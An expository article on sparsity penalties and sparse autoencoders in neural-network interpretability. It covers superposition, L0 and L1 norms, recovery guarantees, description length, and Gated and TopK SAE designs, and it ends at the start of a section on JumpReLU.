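# Sparsity penalties and human-readable explanations of neural networks

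## What is a sparse representation, and what counts as a readable explanation?

A sparsity penalty is a term in a machine-learning model's training objective that pushes many of the model's numbers toward zero. Statisticians have used such penalties since the 1990s to pick out the few variables that matter in a regression. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs, now use them to rewrite the internal numbers of language models as short lists of active parts. Both groups hope that a list too long for people to read becomes readable when it is shortened. How far that hope is justified depends on what the penalty shortens and on what "read" means.

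### Activations, neurons and directions

An artificial neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. One common function is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training sets the weights, but the usual procedure does not favour weights that a person can understand.

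A layer's activation vector is the list of numbers it produces for a given input. A language model produces one at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). In a layer that ends in a ReLU, each entry of the vector belongs to one neuron, and the neuron is active when its entry is above zero. A vector with 512 entries is also a point in a 512-dimensional space in which each neuron is one axis. That space has infinitely many other directions, each a fixed mixture of neurons, and we can measure how far an activation vector extends along any of them.

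Some of these directions carry meaning. The standard example comes from word embeddings, which represent words as vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to "queen", as though the space had one direction for gender and another for royalty. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) generalises from cases like this by treating a network's activation vector as a sum of directions, one for each feature present in the input. A feature is a property that the network represents, such as a clause being in French or a picture containing a dog's snout. The paper tries three definitions of "feature" without firmly committing to any. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some features with a clear meaning have a more complicated geometry, so one direction per feature is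 a simplification.

There is some reason to expect feature directions to line up with individual neurons, because the ReLU acts on each axis separately and so makes the axes special. Researchers have found neurons in image networks that respond to curves and little else, but such neurons seem to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single thing is called monosemantic. Most of the work on sparse codes starts from the practical problem of polysemantic neurons, because a reader learns very little from "neuron 83 is active" if it could mean any of four things.

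The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. If there are more features than neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron. The overlap makes one active feature look like a faint activation of the features it overlaps with, but this interference is small when features are rare and seldom occur together.

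*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number h, which is the first feature minus the second. So h is 1 when only the first feature is present and −1 when only the second is. A decoder made of two ReLUs recovers both features correctly unless they occur together, in which case they cancel and h is 0, as if neither were present. If each feature occurs independently on one input in a hundred, both occur together on one in ten thousand, and the decoder recovers about 99% of the variation in each feature. The best linear decoder recovers at most half of that variation, however rare the features are. One dimension can therefore represent two features if they are sparse and the decoder is nonlinear.

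Researchers observe polysemantic neurons and hypothesise that superposition causes them, but such neurons can also occur without superposition. In the simplest example, from Shi and colleagues, two features lie along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Each neuron responds to both features, even though the features don't overlap, and rotating the directions back would give each feature its own neuron. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that earlier work showed polysemantic neurons can also arise incidentally, from noise or from sparse regularisation itself.

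### Counting what is not zero

Take a vector with six entries:

(0, 2, 0, 0, −1, 0)

A vector is sparse when most of its entries equal zero. Suppose a sparse vector has only two non-zero entries, with absolute values 2 and 1. Its L0, the number of non-zero entries, is 2, and its L1, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, is 2 + 1 = 3. A vector whose six entries all equal 0.5 also has an L1 of 3, but its L0 is 6. Halving every entry of the first vector lowers its L1 to 1.5 but leaves its L0 at 2.

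"Few active parts" means a low L0. L1 is commonly used in its place because it changes gradually, which makes it much easier to minimise. This substitution works only when something else keeps the vector from shrinking. Spreading the first vector's length evenly over all six entries makes each entry about 0.91 and raises the L1 from 3 to about 5.5. At a fixed length, then, a vector with a few large entries has a lower L1 than one with many small entries.

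Designers can impose sparsity on a model's code, its weights or coefficients, or its input. The code is the list of numbers the model computes for each input. In a sparse code, only a few entries are non-zero for any one input, but different inputs use different entries, and the full list may have many thousands. Sparse weights make the model itself smaller, because a weight set to zero stays zero for every input. When sparsity is imposed on the input, an explanation keeps a few words of a text as the basis for a prediction and drops the rest. The words kept are called a rationale. Even if a rationale is only five words long, the network that turns those words into a prediction can still be large and opaque.

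### Two papers from 1996

The founding papers on sparse codes and sparse models appeared in the same year. Olshausen and Field wrote the one on sparse codes, *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, to explain why cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to short, oriented edges at particular places. They conjectured that any natural image can be represented with a small number of descriptors from a large set. To test this, they described small image patches as weighted sums of learned patterns, and minimised the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty for spreading activity over many patterns. They trained 192 patterns on 16 by 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. Nearly all the patterns were localised, oriented edges, much like those the cells respond to. Three different formulas for the penalty,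 including the absolute value, gave qualitatively the same result.

The procedure contained no information about edges. The experiment still matters to people who want to read neural networks because requiring both sparseness and accuracy produced parts that a person recognises at once. But the paper was about vision, and its measure of success was resemblance to cortical cells. A sequel, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997), covers the "overcomplete" case, in which the code has more elements than the input has dimensions. Superposition calls for this kind of code.

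*Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) proposed fitting a linear regression by least squares while holding the L1 norm of its coefficients below a chosen bound. If the bound is tight enough, some coefficients become exactly zero, and Tibshirani writes in the summary that the method "hence gives interpretable models". His example uses eight clinical measurements to predict the level of prostate-specific antigen in men awaiting surgery for prostate cancer. The lasso kept three measurements: the volume of the cancer, the weight of the prostate, and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles.

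The word "hence" there assumes that zeros make a model interpretable. Tibshirani argues, reasonably, that an analyst facing many predictors would like to know the smaller set with the strongest effects, but his simulations score the lasso by its error and do not test interpretability. When he refitted his own example model on 200 resampled versions of the data, the central 90% of the values for the prostate weight coefficient included zero, so one of the three selected predictors was not secure. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, later stated the general rule that one should not interpret the coefficients at all if small changes in the data alter which ones are nonzero.

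### The sparse autoencoder

The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, applies the overcomplete sparse code to the inside of a neural network. It is a small separate network, and researchers train it on the activation vectors of the network that they want to study, which they leave unchanged. Its basic form fits in one line:

x ≈ Wz + b, with z sparse

Here x is an activation vector, z is the code, W is a matrix and b is a constant vector. Each entry of z is a latent. Each latent has a corresponding column of W, called its decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The columns together make up the dictionary. The SAE computes z from x with a layer much like those described above, usually one set of weighted sums followed by a ReLU. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons. The SAE they examined most closely had 4,096 latents, and their largest had 131,072.

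Because the SAE has many more latents than there are neurons, infinitely many codes z would reproduce the same activation vector x equally well. Sparsity narrows the choice, since the SAE should choose a code that writes x as a sum of only a few dictionary directions. If the superposition hypothesis is right, those few should be the features that the network had packed together.

That "if" is the reason to distinguish latents from features. A latent is an entry of z, and it exists once someone has trained an SAE. A feature is a variable that the studied network is assumed to represent, whether or not any latent matches it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) assumed that activation vectors are sparse sums of unknown directions, and looked for a dictionary in which each of those directions has a close match.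 Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are fundamentally made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, but they found similar latents in different models and took this as a sign of something real. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both things, so a sentence such as "the SAE found 4,096 features" assumes that the latents match features, which needs to be shown.

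### Three meanings of "readable"

Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that many papers claim interpretability without defining it, and argued that the word covers several distinct ideas. Three of these ideas matter for sparse methods.

The most modest standard for a readable explanation is that a person can name what a unit responds to. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of using SAEs for discovery, requires the unit's values to track the presence or absence of a single concept. Since nobody can inspect many thousands of latents by hand, researchers usually automate the test. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, a language model reads samples of text on which a latent is active and writes a label, then uses the label to predict the latent's activity on other text. The automated interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted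 and actual activity. Among the first five latents in one of their dictionaries, the label about the letter "W" and words that begin with it scored 0.55, while the label about legal terms and court cases scored 0.19. A third label, "actions performed by a subject or object", is readable English but scored −0.11, which means its predictions were slightly negatively correlated with the latent's activity.

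A second meaning is what Lipton calls simulatability. In the strict sense, a model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the output in reasonable time. More loosely, simulatability is how well someone can predict what a model will do from what they are shown. Lipton mentions the lasso as the usual example, but he denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are inherently readable. A linear model with enough terms is too large for anyone to work through, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow than a deep tree.

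An explanation can also be judged by whether it is faithful, meaning that it reports what the model computes. Murdoch and colleagues call this descriptive accuracy and distinguish it from predictive accuracy, which is how well the model fits the world. Lipton discusses a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma, because hospitals had treated such patients more aggressively. A faithful explanation would have to report that asthma lowers the predicted risk, even though the model should not be used to decide who gets treated first.

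None of the three guarantees the others. A complete list of a network's weights is as faithful as a description can be, but no one can read it. A regression on three variables labelled only v1, v2 and v3 is easy to simulate, but nobody could say what it is about. A latent may have a clear, accurate label even though the network does not use the direction it stands for. Shi and colleagues warn about this last case, and they grade claims about features on six levels. The lowest is that some decoder can extract information about the feature from the activations. Higher levels include the claims that one has identified the feature's direction, and that changing the activations along that direction changes behaviour through the proposed mechanism. The highest level, well above what a good label establishes, requires the account to predict what the network will do under changes that were not used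 to fit it.

A sparsity penalty acts on a count or a sum, and not directly on any of these things. The L0 of the six-entry vector above is 2 whether its second entry stands for Korean text alone or for Korean text and HTTP requests together. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged this gap in their method. They wanted latents with understandable triggers and understandable effects on the rest of the network, and they wanted the latents together to account for much of what the layer does. Their training objective measured only the reconstruction error and the L1 of the code. It didn't use a latent's effect on the model's output, so they could later use those effects as an independent check. They also spent quite some time looking for a single measure of whether an SAE was working, like test error for an ordinary model, but found none that satisfied them.

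## Why should fewer active parts make a representation readable?

Researchers have given several reasons to expect a sparsity penalty to make a representation readable, if only indirectly. Sparsity could determine which directions to examine, help recover the variables that the network uses, or leave less to read. Each can be true without the others.

### Choosing the axes

We can describe the same activation vectors in infinitely many coordinate systems, and reconstruction error alone gives no reason to pick one. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with word embeddings. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse, the model behaves exactly as before, but every coordinate now means something else. Similarly, if Wz reconstructs an activation vector from a code z, then so does (WR⁻¹)(Rz) for any rotation R. Each entry of Rz is a mixture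 of the entries of z, so someone who had worked out what the old entries stood for would have to start again.

A sparsity penalty removes most of the freedom to rotate a representation, because rotation preserves a vector's length but can change its L1 norm. For example, rotating the code (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and raises the L1 norm from 1 to 1.41. Zhao (2026) states more generally in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that if examples tend to activate one coordinate at a time, most rotations destroy the sparsity, and only the original axes keep it.

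How much depends on "one at a time" is easy to check. Take two equally common concepts that are each either present or absent. An input with only one of them has the code (1, 0) or (0, 1), and an input with both has (1, 1). Turning the axes by 45 degrees raises the L1 of the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) from 1 to 1.41, but lowers that of (1, 1) from 2 to 1.41. On average, the original axes have the lower L1 as long as fewer than about 59% of the inputs that contain one concept also contain the other. Beyond that point the rotated axes are cheaper, and one of them stands for the two concepts together. (The calculation allows negative entries, which a ReLU encoder rules out.)

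The sparsity penalty does not fully determine the representation. Zhao points out that the order of the latents is arbitrary, and that one can double a decoder direction and halve its latent unless the training procedure fixes the scale. These ambiguities are harmless, but a more serious one arises when two features always occur together in the data, because no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

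The rotation argument therefore explains why sparsity leads to particular axes, and why those axes depend on what occurs together. It doesn't yet give a reason to think the network itself uses those axes.

### When the sparsest code is the right one

If a network builds its activation vectors as sparse sums of feature directions, would the sparsest code recover those features? Signal processing has a simpler version of this problem, in which the dictionary is known and only the code has to be found. Even then, Donoho and Elad (2003) note in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* that finding the sparsest code generally requires a combinatorial search. A dictionary of 3,200 directions, for example, contains about 2.8 quadrillion sets of five.

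Even a completed search leaves a doubt, because a different set of five might reproduce the vector just as well. The classical guarantee against this uses the dictionary's coherence, μ, which is the largest absolute cosine between any two of its directions. Suppose a code with k non-zero entries reproduces a vector exactly. If

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

then no other code with k or fewer non-zero entries reproduces it. Under the same condition, minimising L1 finds this code without the combinatorial search, which gives L1 a better justification than convenience.

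To prove uniqueness, suppose two different codes, each with k active entries, gave the same vector. Subtracting one from the other leaves at most 2k directions whose weighted sum is zero. The other directions in that sum must cancel the one with the largest weight. Each can cancel at most a fraction μ of it, and there are at most 2k − 1 of them, so (2k − 1)μ must be at least 1. When k is below the bound, (2k − 1)μ is less than 1, so the second code cannot exist.

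The bound is strict when a dictionary is crowded. However one arranges 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, some pair has an absolute cosine of at least

√((3,200 − 100) / (100 × 3,199)) ≈ 0.098

The best possible bound is then ½(1 + 1/0.098), or about 5.6, so the theorem guarantees uniqueness for at most 5 active entries. With the same number of directions drawn at random, the largest cosine between any two is around 0.5, so the guarantee covers only one active entry.

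SAEs in actual use fall well outside the range where the theorem guarantees uniqueness. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) discusses an SAE for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The SAE has 25,000 latents for a 768-dimensional space, and about 65 of them are active on each token. For a dictionary of that size, the theorem can guarantee uniqueness for at most 14 active latents.

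The condition covers the worst case and is sufficient but not necessary, so this isn't evidence that the codes are wrong. If every set of 100 of the 3,200 directions is linearly independent, which is almost certain for randomly drawn directions, the same subtraction shows that codes with up to 50 active entries are unique. But that result assumes the codes reproduce the vector exactly. With a little noise, two quite different codes can come so close to the same vector that we can't tell from the data which is correct. The result also doesn't provide a method for finding the code.

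An SAE's encoder computes every latent in a single step, without searching. In Zhao's account of interference, projecting an activation vector onto one feature's direction gives that feature's value, plus the value of every other active feature multiplied by the cosine between the two directions. Suppose that five features are active, each with value 1, and that every cosine is between −0.098 and 0.098. The projection is then at least 1 − 4 × 0.098 = 0.61 for an active feature and at most 5 × 0.098 = 0.49 for an inactive one, so a threshold between these values identifies exactly the five active features. With six active features the ranges can overlap, since an active one may fall to 0.51 and an inactive one may reach 0.59. Unequal values make the problem worse, because interference from strongly active features can hide a weakly active one.

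The classical recovery theorems assume a fixed dictionary and a correct model of the data. An SAE has to learn its dictionary from the same activation vectors it encodes, without knowing how many features there are or how many are active at once, and a wrong direction spoils the code for every input that needs it. The activations are also noisy and come from a nonlinear network. Zhao therefore states a recovery result for SAEs only as an intuition. The intuition doesn't guarantee recovery, but it is still useful because it shows that having few active features and directions that overlap little would help.

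### What a short list costs

The most obvious argument for sparsity is that a list of 65 active latents is easier to go through than a list of 768 numbers. This argument doesn't depend on any theory of the network, but it does depend on each latent making sense by itself. Ayonrinde and colleagues call this requirement independent additivity, meaning that the explanation of a whole code should be roughly the sum of the explanations of its entries. If latents made sense only in combination, a reader of an SAE with 4,096 latents would have more than eight million pairs to consider, as well as any larger groups.

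An SAE's decoder meets the requirement for reconstruction, because each latent adds the same direction whatever else is active. But Zhao warns that editing a latent can change attention patterns, gates and normalisation in the rest of the language model. The combined effect of two latents on the output may therefore differ from the sum of their separate effects.

The list of active latents can be too short. With a separate dictionary entry for every activation vector in the data, a code could reconstruct each vector perfectly using one active latent, an L0 of 1. But the code would be a lookup table, and a reader would learn nothing from it about what different inputs have in common.

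Ayonrinde and colleagues rule out this solution with the minimum description length principle. Among explanations that are accurate enough, the principle selects the one that takes the fewest bits to transmit. Imagine sending activation vectors to a friend who already has the decoder. For each active latent you must send its value and also its number, so that the friend knows which one you mean. The cost for each token is at most roughly

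L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits

where B is the number of bits for one value and D is the number of latents. Doubling the dictionary therefore adds one bit for every active latent. A wider dictionary saves bits only if it lowers L0 enough to make up for the longer names. With 7 bits for each value, the formula gives these costs for GPT-2:

| What is sent for each token | Active entries | Entries to choose from | Bits |
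|---|---|---|---|
| The activation vector itself | 768 | no choice needed | 5,376 |
| The SAE's code | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry for each possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | about 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for the lookup table because they multiply the 1,999 bits for the name by the 7 bits for the value, but their own formula adds them. The SAE still needs the fewest bits, though by a much smaller margin than their figure suggests. As they acknowledge, the comparison also favours the SAE because its reconstruction explains only 93% of the variance, while the other two lose nothing. However, the comparison favours the lookup table by leaving out the bits needed to send the dictionary. That number is negligible for an SAE of fixed size that encodes a great many tokens, but would be astronomical for a lookup table.

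In one experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of various widths were compared at the same reconstruction error. The narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small fragments of digits, while the very wide ones with few active latents learned something close to whole digits from the training set. The description length was lowest in between, where the latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This illustrates why a sparser representation can fail to be more readable. However, the images are simple, and the strokes were judged to be the more meaningful parts by looking at a sample of latents.

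L0 and description length also disagree in a simple example. Two concepts each occur on 10% of inputs, independently, so both occur together on 1%. One SAE has a latent for each concept. Another has three latents: one for the first concept alone, one for the second alone, and one for both together. Both SAEs reconstruct equally well, but the three-latent SAE has a lower average L0, 0.19 against 0.20, because it never uses two latents at once. Yet its latents take more bits per input to describe, 0.954 against 0.938. If the concepts instead occur together on 8% of inputs, the three-latent SAE takes only 0.685 bits, while the two-latent SAE still takes 0.938. An L0 penalty favours the extra latent in both cases, even though it shortens the description only when the combination is common enough.

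An informal 2023 note in *Circuits Updates*, by the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, had already proposed defining features as the simplest factorisation of the activations, counting the bits needed for both the dictionary and the code. The team generated sparse vectors, projected them into 32 dimensions, and tried to recover them with dictionaries of different sizes. The curve of error against total information turned sharply where the dictionary size matched the true number of factors. The team wrote that finding such turns in real data would be significant evidence for real features. Ayonrinde and colleagues report a similar turn on MNIST, but the true number of factors there is unknown. We would also expect a minimum whenever one term falls with dictionary size and another rises, so the MNIST result is weaker evidence than the synthetic one.

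Bits are a poor measure of reading effort. Naming one latent among 25,000 takes 14.6 bits whether its label is "Korean text" or a phrase nobody understands. The friend in the example also has the decoder from the start, while a human reader has to learn what each latent means. Ayonrinde and colleagues concede in a footnote that someone would still have to translate the latents into natural language.

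### What the arguments assume

Together, the arguments rest on five premises about the network:

- **Features exist.** The network works with distinct variables that one can pick out and count.
- **They are linear.** Each feature has a direction, and the directions add up. Anthropic's team called this one of their most fundamental assumptions and wrote that it "isn't known to be true". The evidence they found most persuasive came from a model trained on the board game Othello, where the assumption led to a prediction that contradicted the findings of the time and later proved correct.
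- **They are sparse.** Only a few are active on any one input. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to squeeze five features into two dimensions. When the features were dense, it stored the two most important and dropped the rest, and it packed in more only when they were sparse. This ties superposition to sparsity, but they had chosen the features themselves, and they said it was very unclear what carries over to real networks.
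- **They are roughly independent.** No two of them almost always occur together.
- **They match human concepts.** A person who saw when a feature was active could say what it was.

The premise about human concepts does not follow from the others. Suppose one network satisfies all five premises, and a second network produces the same activation vectors across a collection of texts but assigns them to different texts at random. The features are as linear, sparse and independent as before, and an SAE trained on either network would learn the same dictionary, with the same L0 and reconstruction error. But a latent that is active on Korean text in the first network is active on a random assortment of texts in the second, and no label could describe it. Readability depends on how codes relate to inputs, which neither the sparsity penalty nor the reconstruction error measures.

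Unlike a shuffled network, one that predicts text well has to track distinctions that matter in what people write, and many of those will be distinctions that people also draw. This is a good reason to expect some readable features, but it comes from the training task, not from sparsity. There can also be exceptions. Zhao notes that a model may rely on shortcuts, or on internal variables whose meaning only partly matches the label a person gives them.

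### A theory of atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) turn the premises about existence, linearity and sparsity into a falsifiable theory. They postulate that a model's representation of every input is exactly Az, where A contains M feature directions and z has at most K non-zero entries, all positive. They also require that A never map two different sparse codes to nearly the same vector. This requirement serves the same purpose as low coherence in the classical guarantee.

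Peng and colleagues prove from the postulate that the dictionary is rigid. Earlier uniqueness proofs compared only dictionaries with the same number of directions, M, and the same number of active entries, K. Peng and colleagues show that the features are atoms in the sense that no dictionary can describe all the representations exactly with fewer than K active entries, and any dictionary with fewer than M directions needs at least 2K active entries on some input. The proof assumes that every set of K features occurs together on some inputs, with sufficiently varied values. This is a strong assumption, since there are more than 10¹²⁸ ways to choose 32 features out of 131,072.

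To show why rigidity is plausible, they describe a person who looks out of the window each day at a tree beside a sidewalk. With a very small vocabulary, the person might coin the word "sidewalktree". This saves space until the person needs to describe a tree with no sidewalk, which takes "sidewalktree" plus another word meaning "no sidewalk". With separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk", that description would take only the word "tree".

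Real SAEs probably have far fewer latents than the network has features, and they never reconstruct perfectly. Peng and colleagues address this case with a further theorem, which they call the recovery principle. A dictionary that is too small, but close to the best possible for its size, should still recover the most common atoms, and larger dictionaries should recover more of them. The theorem assumes that the number of active entries equals K and that, for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other. (A separate theorem covers features that are special cases of others.) Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is fairly weak. If the frequency of features falls off with the square of their rank, the guaranteed number of atoms grows only with the square root of the dictionary size, so quadrupling the dictionary doubles that number. In their simulations, SAEs recovered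 many more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

If the theory is right, latents from small SAEs should reappear in all larger ones, SAEs trained on different texts should share latents, and large enough SAEs should recover both general and specific features. These predictions conflict with a common view that latents are unstable, which is based on earlier studies that found different latents after changing only the SAE's random seed or size.

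Peng and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, one from Google and one from Nvidia, using 90 million texts. They counted two latents as a match if the cosine between their decoder directions was at least 0.7. That allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, which is much closer than chance would give, because random directions in spaces of 3,072 or 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular. Of the latents in the SAEs of size 4,096, 72.6% for the Google model and 69.4% for the Nvidia model had a match in all five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different sets of texts shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation without any sparsity, the figure was at most 15% and typically about 1%. The two largest SAE sizes were best at recovering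 known general and specific features, such as countries and their cities.

The results make it harder to dismiss latents as accidents of one training run. They support the postulate less directly, because about 30% of the latents in the SAEs of size 4,096 did not persist, and agreement between SAEs doesn't show that the model computes with the directions they agree on. The results also come from an embedding model, which condenses a whole text into one vector. Peng and colleagues suggest the internal activations of language models, where most work on SAEs takes place, as a natural next step.

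The theory does not address human concepts. Its proposers call the readability of latents "not obvious a priori", and suggest as a hypothesis that people and models both rely on sparse representations, which would push both towards the same concepts. They found shared latents across the two embedding models, with subjects such as mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and species of milkvetch. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents matched when the required correlation between their activities was 0.7, and 27,000 when it was 0.5. But both models learned from text that people wrote, so the overlap could come from that text as easily as from sparsity.

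## How does a sparsity penalty work, and what are its side effects?

Recovery theorems describe the code that an ideal method would find. A real SAE learns its code through gradual training on a particular loss function, which affects the result. An L1 penalty makes active latents activate too weakly, and training can leave most of a dictionary permanently unused. Newer designs avoid the weak activations but have drawbacks of their own, and unused latents have to be addressed separately.

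### One training step

Most later papers take the recipe of Bricken and colleagues as their baseline. Training begins with random weights and a large collection of activation vectors. Each step takes a batch of these vectors and does the following for every vector x:

1. Subtract the constant vector b from x, multiply by an encoder matrix V, and add a bias c. This gives one number for each latent, called its pre-activation.
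2. Apply the ReLU to the pre-activations. The result is the code z.
3. Decode the code into a reconstruction, x̂ = Wz + b.
4. Compute the loss, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.
5. Find the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Average it over the batch, and move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.
6. Rescale each decoder direction to length 1.

The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 norm of the code multiplied by λ, which researchers choose before training. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Since λ controls L0 only indirectly, researchers usually train several SAEs with different values of λ and measure the L0 of each.

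The penalty would not work without the last step, which rescales the decoder directions to a fixed length. Suppose a latent has the value 2 and its decoder direction has length 1, so it adds a vector of length 2 to the reconstruction. If we divide the latent by ten and make the direction ten times longer, the reconstruction and the L0 stay the same, but the latent's L1 falls from 2 to 0.2. Without the rescaling, training could repeat this until the penalty was close to zero, with just as many latents active as before.

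*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes another way to close this loophole, which researchers at Anthropic had introduced. The penalty multiplies each latent's activation by the length of its decoder direction. The penalty on the latent in the example is then 2 both before the change (2 × 1) and after it (0.2 × 10), so shrinking the code no longer lowers the penalty.

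### Why L1 produces zeros and shrinks everything else

One latent is enough to show what the L1 penalty does. Let its decoder direction have length 1, and let x now be a single positive number, the extent of the activation vector along that direction. The part of the loss that depends on the latent is

(x − z)² + λ|z|

For positive z, the slope of this expression is −2(x − z) + λ. The slope is zero at z = x − λ/2, which is the best value if it is positive. If x is below λ/2, the slope is positive for every z above zero, so any activity increases the loss and the best value is exactly 0.

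With λ = 1, an input of 3 gives 2.5, with a loss of 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. A perfect reconstruction, z = 3, would have a loss of 3. An input of 0.4 gives 0. Statisticians call this rule soft thresholding, and it is also how the lasso removes variables when the predictors are uncorrelated. An SAE's encoder can apply it using a bias of −0.5, which subtracts 0.5 from the input, and a ReLU, which replaces anything negative with zero.

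Other penalties behave differently, as the best values of z for λ = 1 show:

| Penalty | Best z | x = 3 | x = 0.8 | x = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1: λ times the size of z | x − λ/2, or 0 if that is negative | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| L2: λ times the square of z | x / (1 + λ) | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| L0: λ whenever z is not 0 | x if x² is above λ, otherwise 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The L2 penalty shrinks every value but never makes one exactly zero. Its slope, 2λz, approaches zero as z does, so moving z slightly away from zero adds almost no penalty and always improves the reconstruction a little. The slope of the L1 penalty is λ however small z is, so for a weak input, moving z away from zero would increase the penalty more than it reduced the reconstruction error, and z stays at zero.

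The L0 penalty removes weak values and leaves strong ones unchanged, which is what researchers want. But the penalty is the same for a latent at 3 as at 0.001, so its slope is zero everywhere except at z = 0, where the penalty jumps. Gradient descent can't use it directly, because the gradient contains no information about how to make fewer latents active.

The L1 penalty is therefore a compromise, and its side effect is shrinkage, the systematic underestimation of active values. Shrinkage also distorts the ratios between values. Subtracting 0.5 removes 17% of an input of 3 and 63% of an input of 0.8, so the larger value goes from just under four times the smaller to more than eight times. Someone who reads a latent's value as the strength of a concept would be misled most about the weaker concepts.

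In a real SAE, many overlapping latents are active together, so the formula isn't exact, but the effect remains. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) tested for it by holding an SAE's decoder and choice of active latents fixed and searching for the latent values that best reconstructed the activations. For SAEs trained with L1, these values were on average higher than the encoder's. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) found that the reconstructions of L1-trained SAEs were also too short, and increasingly so as λ rose.

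### Gated SAEs

An encoder's output determines which latents are active and how strongly, but only the choice of latents needs a sparsity penalty. The Gated SAE, which a team at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, separates these two roles by computing a gate and a magnitude for each latent. The latent equals the magnitude if the gate is positive and zero otherwise. The L1 penalty applies only to the gates, so it no longer shrinks the magnitudes.

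The on/off step has no useful slope either, so the gates need another source of gradient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues put the L1 penalty on the positive part of the gate numbers and added a second task, which is to reconstruct x from those same numbers using a frozen copy of the decoder. Freezing the copy keeps the shrunken gate values from affecting the real decoder. When they let the second task train the real decoder too, performance fell.

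Researchers compared Gated and ordinary SAEs on three language models, the largest of which, Gemma-7B, has 7 billion parameters. They measured fidelity by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and recording how much worse the model predicted text. At typical settings, the Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents for similar fidelity. Gated SAEs use two decoding passes, which raise the computation for each training step by 50%, so the researchers gave the ordinary SAEs dictionaries 50% larger to compensate. The researchers and their colleagues also rated latents without knowing which type of SAE each came from, and found the two types about equally readable.

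To test how much of the Gated SAE's gain came from undoing shrinkage, the team took a finished L1-trained SAE for a one-layer language model, froze its directions, and trained only a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but recovered only a small part of the gain. Gao and colleagues' search for better latent values also closed only part of the gap between L1-trained SAEs and their own design. The L1 penalty therefore seems both to make the right latents too weak and to lead training to worse directions, which later corrections to the values can't repair.

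Some of the gap may be easier to close, though. L1-trained SAEs tend to have many weakly active latents. Gao and colleagues found that training with a low λ and discarding the weak activations afterwards is sometimes more efficient than reaching the same L0 with a higher λ.

### TopK: a limit instead of a penalty

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI removed the penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the k largest pre-activations for each input and sets the rest to zero, an idea that Makhzani and Frey had published in 2013. If k is 2 and the pre-activations are 5, 4, 3 and 0.2, the code is (5, 4, 0, 0). The loss is the squared reconstruction error, so no penalty shrinks the 5 and the 4, and the same search for better values found no bias in TopK SAEs. Researchers can also set L0 directly by choosing k. They no longer need unit-length directions to stop the code from shrinking, but Gao and colleagues kept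 the directions at unit length because this slightly improved the reconstruction.

On GPT-2 Small, with 32,768 latents, TopK reconstructed activations better than the L1 recipe at the same L0 and about as well as the Gated SAE. At an L0 of 128, its lead over the L1 recipe grew with dictionary size. The largest SAE in the paper had 16 million latents and used activations from GPT-4.

A fixed k has drawbacks. Every token gets exactly k active latents, whether it is a full stop or the key word of a legal argument, which Gao and colleagues call "likely suboptimal". The method also provides no way to determine which k suits the data. Finally, the trained SAE is tied to the k used in training. When Gao and colleagues let more latents through after training, reconstruction improved for values slightly above k, then got much worse. Training on two values of k together largely solved this, but gave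 slightly worse results at the original k.

### JumpReLU: training a threshold

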